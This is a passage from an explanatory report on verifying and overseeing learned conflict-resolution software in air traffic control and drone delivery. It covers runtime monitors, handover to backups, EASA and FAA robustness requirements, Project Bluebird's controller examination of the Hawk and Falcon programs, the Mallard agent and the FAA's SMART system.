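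Some changes are hard to detect in the monitor's data. For example, a persistent 60 m position error can leave every input within its usual range. A monitor of this kind also cannot be expected to raise an alarm when a policy fails in ordinary conditions, as the ACAS Xu networks did at speeds and distances within their training range.

An alarm can also come too late to be useful. If traffic around a parcel depot becomes too dense, detecting it does not remove the drones already there. If the limit is 150 drones per square nautical mile, the density is rising by 10 per minute, and a stop on departures takes five minutes to have an effect, the alarm would have to sound at a density of 100. An unexpected turn gives even less warning, because the monitor can detect it only after it has begun.

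### Handing over the hardest conflicts

In the running example, a drone has 25 seconds to move 40 m sideways, which requires a speed of 1.6 m/s. If the monitor needs 5 seconds to detect a problem and backup software takes over at once, the required speed rises to 2 m/s. If a remote pilot takes over instead and needs another 15 seconds to understand the situation, only 5 seconds remain and the drone has to move at 8 m/s.

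The backup also receives an unusually difficult set of conflicts. Suppose the learned resolver hands over one conflict in 100, and the backup fails in 20% of those but in only 1% of ordinary conflicts. The combined system then fails in one conflict in 500, whereas multiplying the handover rate by the backup's ordinary failure rate would give one in 10,000. An evaluation therefore has to test the backup on the situations that trigger a handover, starting from the positions and speeds at which the resolver leaves the aircraft.

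A hand-written backup such as MVP may receive the same false positions as the policy. In the George Washington University tests, a hand-written rule that overrode the policy's actions did not measurably change the number of NMACs. Radar or another independent source of positions would make the backup less likely to fail for the same reason as the policy.

EASA warns that operators may trust a system too much or too little, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It wants that person to have a workable role that includes training, alerts, recovery, and the ability to override the system. One controller could not realistically take over separation for a hundred drones, which would mean watching 4,950 pairs. The controller could stop departures or close a route while software on each drone handles the conflicts already under way.

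Controllers have more time with airliners, but a controller who has been watching automation still has to work out what each aircraft is doing and what the software had planned. UK radar pictures update every 6 seconds, so it may take two or three updates to confirm that an aircraft has begun a turn.

### What regulators ask about robustness

EASA's September 2026 paper lists questions for regulators to put to applicants. Does the evidence cover normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions? How has the applicant verified that the model generalises and is robust? How will the operator detect data drift, cyber threats and declining performance after deployment? EASA wants the amount of evidence to increase with the safety risk and with how heavily people rely on the system. The paper sets no numerical threshold for robustness.

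The requirements for a resolver could depend on its role. EASA classifies AI that assists a person as Level 1, AI that acts under human oversight as Level 2, and AI that operates with little or no human intervention as Level 3. A resolver that suggests headings to a controller would be Level 1, while the same resolver separating delivery drones by itself would be Level 3.

These European requirements are not yet final. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, the first part of a two-stage process, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). In June 2026, EASA published draft guidance that extends its framework to reinforcement learning. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the agency was moving towards requirements for each area of aviation.

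In the United States, developers of airborne software usually follow DO-178C, an industry standard that the FAA accepts. Its robustness tests check that the software responds acceptably to abnormal inputs, such as values outside the permitted range. These tests are useful but don't cover the typical weakness of a neural network. An adversarial change of a few metres produces a valid input, so a program that rejects every impossible value could still choose the wrong manoeuvre.

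### Project Bluebird's controller examination

The London simulator is part of Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. To test AI controllers, the project's researchers adapted the first course that NATS trainees take. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes the examination and its first results.

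The course lasts five months and includes about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector called Medway. The software's developers can run the training exercises as often as they like, but the three 30-minute examination exercises stay hidden. An instructor watches each one and grades safety, controlling, planning and coordination (whether aircraft leave the sector as agreed with its neighbours) on a four-point scale. A certified assessor then reads the reports and decides whether each competency is satisfactory, and a candidate must pass all four.

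The researchers tested two programs. Hawk follows rules based on interviews with experts, and Falcon uses an optimisation algorithm to search for efficient routes. Neither is a neural network. After the first round, the developers revised Hawk to detect conflicts earlier and tested it again.

| Program and date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
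| Hawk, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Both programs failed on safety even though the assessor's comments record no losses of separation for either. Controllers have to ensure separation, which means aircraft must stay apart even if they receive no further instructions. Suppose two airliners are on crossing courses at the same altitude, and the controller plans to turn one in two minutes. They may never lose separation, but if the radio failed before the turn, they would still be on course to lose it. The assessor's comments on Hawk list six failures to ensure separation and one unsafe clearance.

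Most simulation studies of learned resolvers would not have counted such cases as failures. A policy that makes a small speed change every few seconds often leaves part of the conflict to later decisions, and a reward that penalises only losses of separation does not discourage this.

### What an examination for people can miss

Three exercises without a loss of separation provide almost no evidence about the failure rate. The 3/N approximation doesn't work for so few trials, and the exact formula gives an upper limit of 63% per exercise. The assessor's judgement adds information to this count, because six failures to ensure separation in three exercises reveal a weakness before it causes an accident.

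Instructors' judgements are fairly consistent. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 recorded runs by trainees and software. The average rank correlation between their scores was 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and they graded software about as consistently as people. Carvell and colleagues call the agreement strong, but instructors can still disagree considerably about a single run.

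The larger difficulty is that passing a test doesn't assure that a neural network can handle slightly different conflicts. An instructor who sees a trainee resolve a crossing conflict can reasonably expect the trainee to manage if one aircraft starts a few hundred metres further north. But a small change in the inputs was enough to make an ACAS Xu network advise the wrong turn. An instructor would recognise such a mistake during one of the three exercises, but it probably wouldn't occur in them.

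The examination also leaves out some difficulties. The software sends its instructions directly to the simulator, so nobody can mishear them, and the developers can switch off the wind if their program can't handle it. For a person, the course is also only an early step towards a licence.

The simulator could fill part of this gap. At 200 times real time, a 30-minute exercise takes 9 seconds, so 1,000 versions with slightly different positions, winds and response times would take two and a half hours. After every instruction, a program could check whether the aircraft would stay apart without further instructions. Instructors would then need to review only the runs that failed this check. This test would apply the controllers' stricter safety standard to enough trials to find failures that depend on small changes.

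Bluebird's published reinforcement learning work is at an earlier stage. *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) trained policies with PPO in scenarios with one or two aircraft. Its method combines a burst of small commands, such as three 10° turns, into the single instruction that a controller would give. The training and test scenarios came from the same random process, so the results don't show how the policies would perform in other conditions.

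### Simulating the outcome before acting

Mallard, another Bluebird program, follows hand-written rules but simulates their consequences before it issues an instruction. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* gives the steps:

1. Plan the most efficient route for every aircraft and simulate the next hour of traffic.
2. Take the earliest predicted conflict and sort it into one of 36 types by the aircraft's headings, relative speed, and whether they are climbing or descending.
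3. Try the first manoeuvre on a ranked list for that type, then simulate the whole sector again.
4. If another conflict appears, try to resolve that one too. After three such changes without a safe plan, go back and try the next manoeuvre.

Because the simulations include slow pilots and lost radio contact, the program searches for plans that meet the controllers' standard of ensured separation. It also ties instructions to positions instead of times. For example, an aircraft rejoins its route once it is more than 5 nautical miles to the side of the other aircraft, even if wind has delayed them both.

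Mallard relies on fixed lanes 7 nautical miles apart. Aircraft with suitable navigation equipment stay within 1 nautical mile of their lane, so those in neighbouring lanes stay at least 5 nautical miles apart. In a head-on conflict, each aircraft can move one lane to its left.

Mallard's developers argue that reinforcement learning policies are hard to verify and explain, often issue many tiny corrections, and are usually trained in simplified airspace. A controller can trace each of Mallard's instructions to a predicted conflict and a standard manoeuvre. If Mallard makes a mistake, its developers can find the rule responsible and change it, whereas retraining a network to fix one error may alter its behaviour elsewhere.

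Hand-written methods can also fail when conditions change. MVP prevents fewer losses of separation when messages arrive late, and in very dense traffic the precomputed avoidance table that Li and colleagues tested was no better than no avoidance. Mallard assumes that aircraft follow instructions, the lanes remain usable and there is no severe weather. It handles conflicts in pairs, and its developers say that dense clusters of aircraft may exceed its abilities.

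If the search fails, Mallard sends both aircraft to unoccupied altitudes and alerts a controller. This brings back the handover problem, because unoccupied altitudes are scarcest in crowded traffic, where the search is most likely to fail. The developers count any use of this fallback as a failure in their tests.

Simulating before acting is only as reliable as the simulator. Mallard uses Bluebird's simulator to check its plans, and its developers test it in the same simulator, so an error in the aircraft model could affect the plan and the test in the same way. A stronger test would use a different model to simulate the traffic. A small number of simulations can also miss a rare conflict. If a plan has a 1% chance of causing a conflict and Mallard tries it in 20 random variations, the plan passes 82% of the time. Mallard repeats the process every few seconds, which gives it further chances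 to detect the conflict.

Speed may be another constraint. With six possible manoeuvres for each conflict, a full search would simulate up to 258 changed plans. At 200 times real time, simulating one hour takes 18 seconds, so running all 258 one after another would take 77 minutes. Most searches should end much sooner, but the hardest cases would need a faster simulator or many processors.

The evidence for Mallard is still limited. UK controllers found its reasoning familiar, and it resolved conflicts in a small number of simplified exercises. But its developers have not yet put it through the full examination, published failure rates, or compared it with a learned policy in the same traffic.

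The strongest part of the argument is that the check doesn't depend on hand-written rules. A learned policy could propose a manoeuvre, and a simulation could reject it if the aircraft would not stay apart under several winds and pilot delays. This would catch many errors in the policy, but not errors in the position data or the simulator.

### What is in use today

Learned conflict resolvers are still at the research stage. Carvell and colleagues state in their account of the examination that no operational system automates controllers' decisions. The most advanced UK tools, iFACTS and iTEC, predict flight paths, flag possible conflicts and let a controller test an instruction before giving it, but they don't suggest which instruction to give. ARGOS, a EUROCONTROL prototype, comes closest to automating those decisions, but it uses hand-written methods and is not yet in operation.

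AI has entered air traffic management in less critical roles. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* that the FAA is extending a system called SMART to all 22 US en-route control centres. SMART uses about 200 data streams to predict congestion and recommend schedule changes. Specialists review the data, local managers decide whether to act, and controllers remain responsible for separation. From its launch on 21 September to 10 November 2026, SMART helped reroute 180 flights, saving an average of 10 minutes each.

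In October, more than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA to suspend SMART until it answered questions about safety evaluation, training and oversight. They wanted to know what standards the system had to meet before nationwide use. The FAA did not address their questions about testing and training when it announced the expansion.

*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) describes Project Bluebird's goal of a live shadow trial, in which software would work on real traffic while human controllers remain in charge. Such a trial would expose the software to real weather, pilots and data faults without putting passengers at risk. But the aircraft would follow the controllers' instructions, so researchers would still have to use simulation to estimate what would have happened if the software had been in control.
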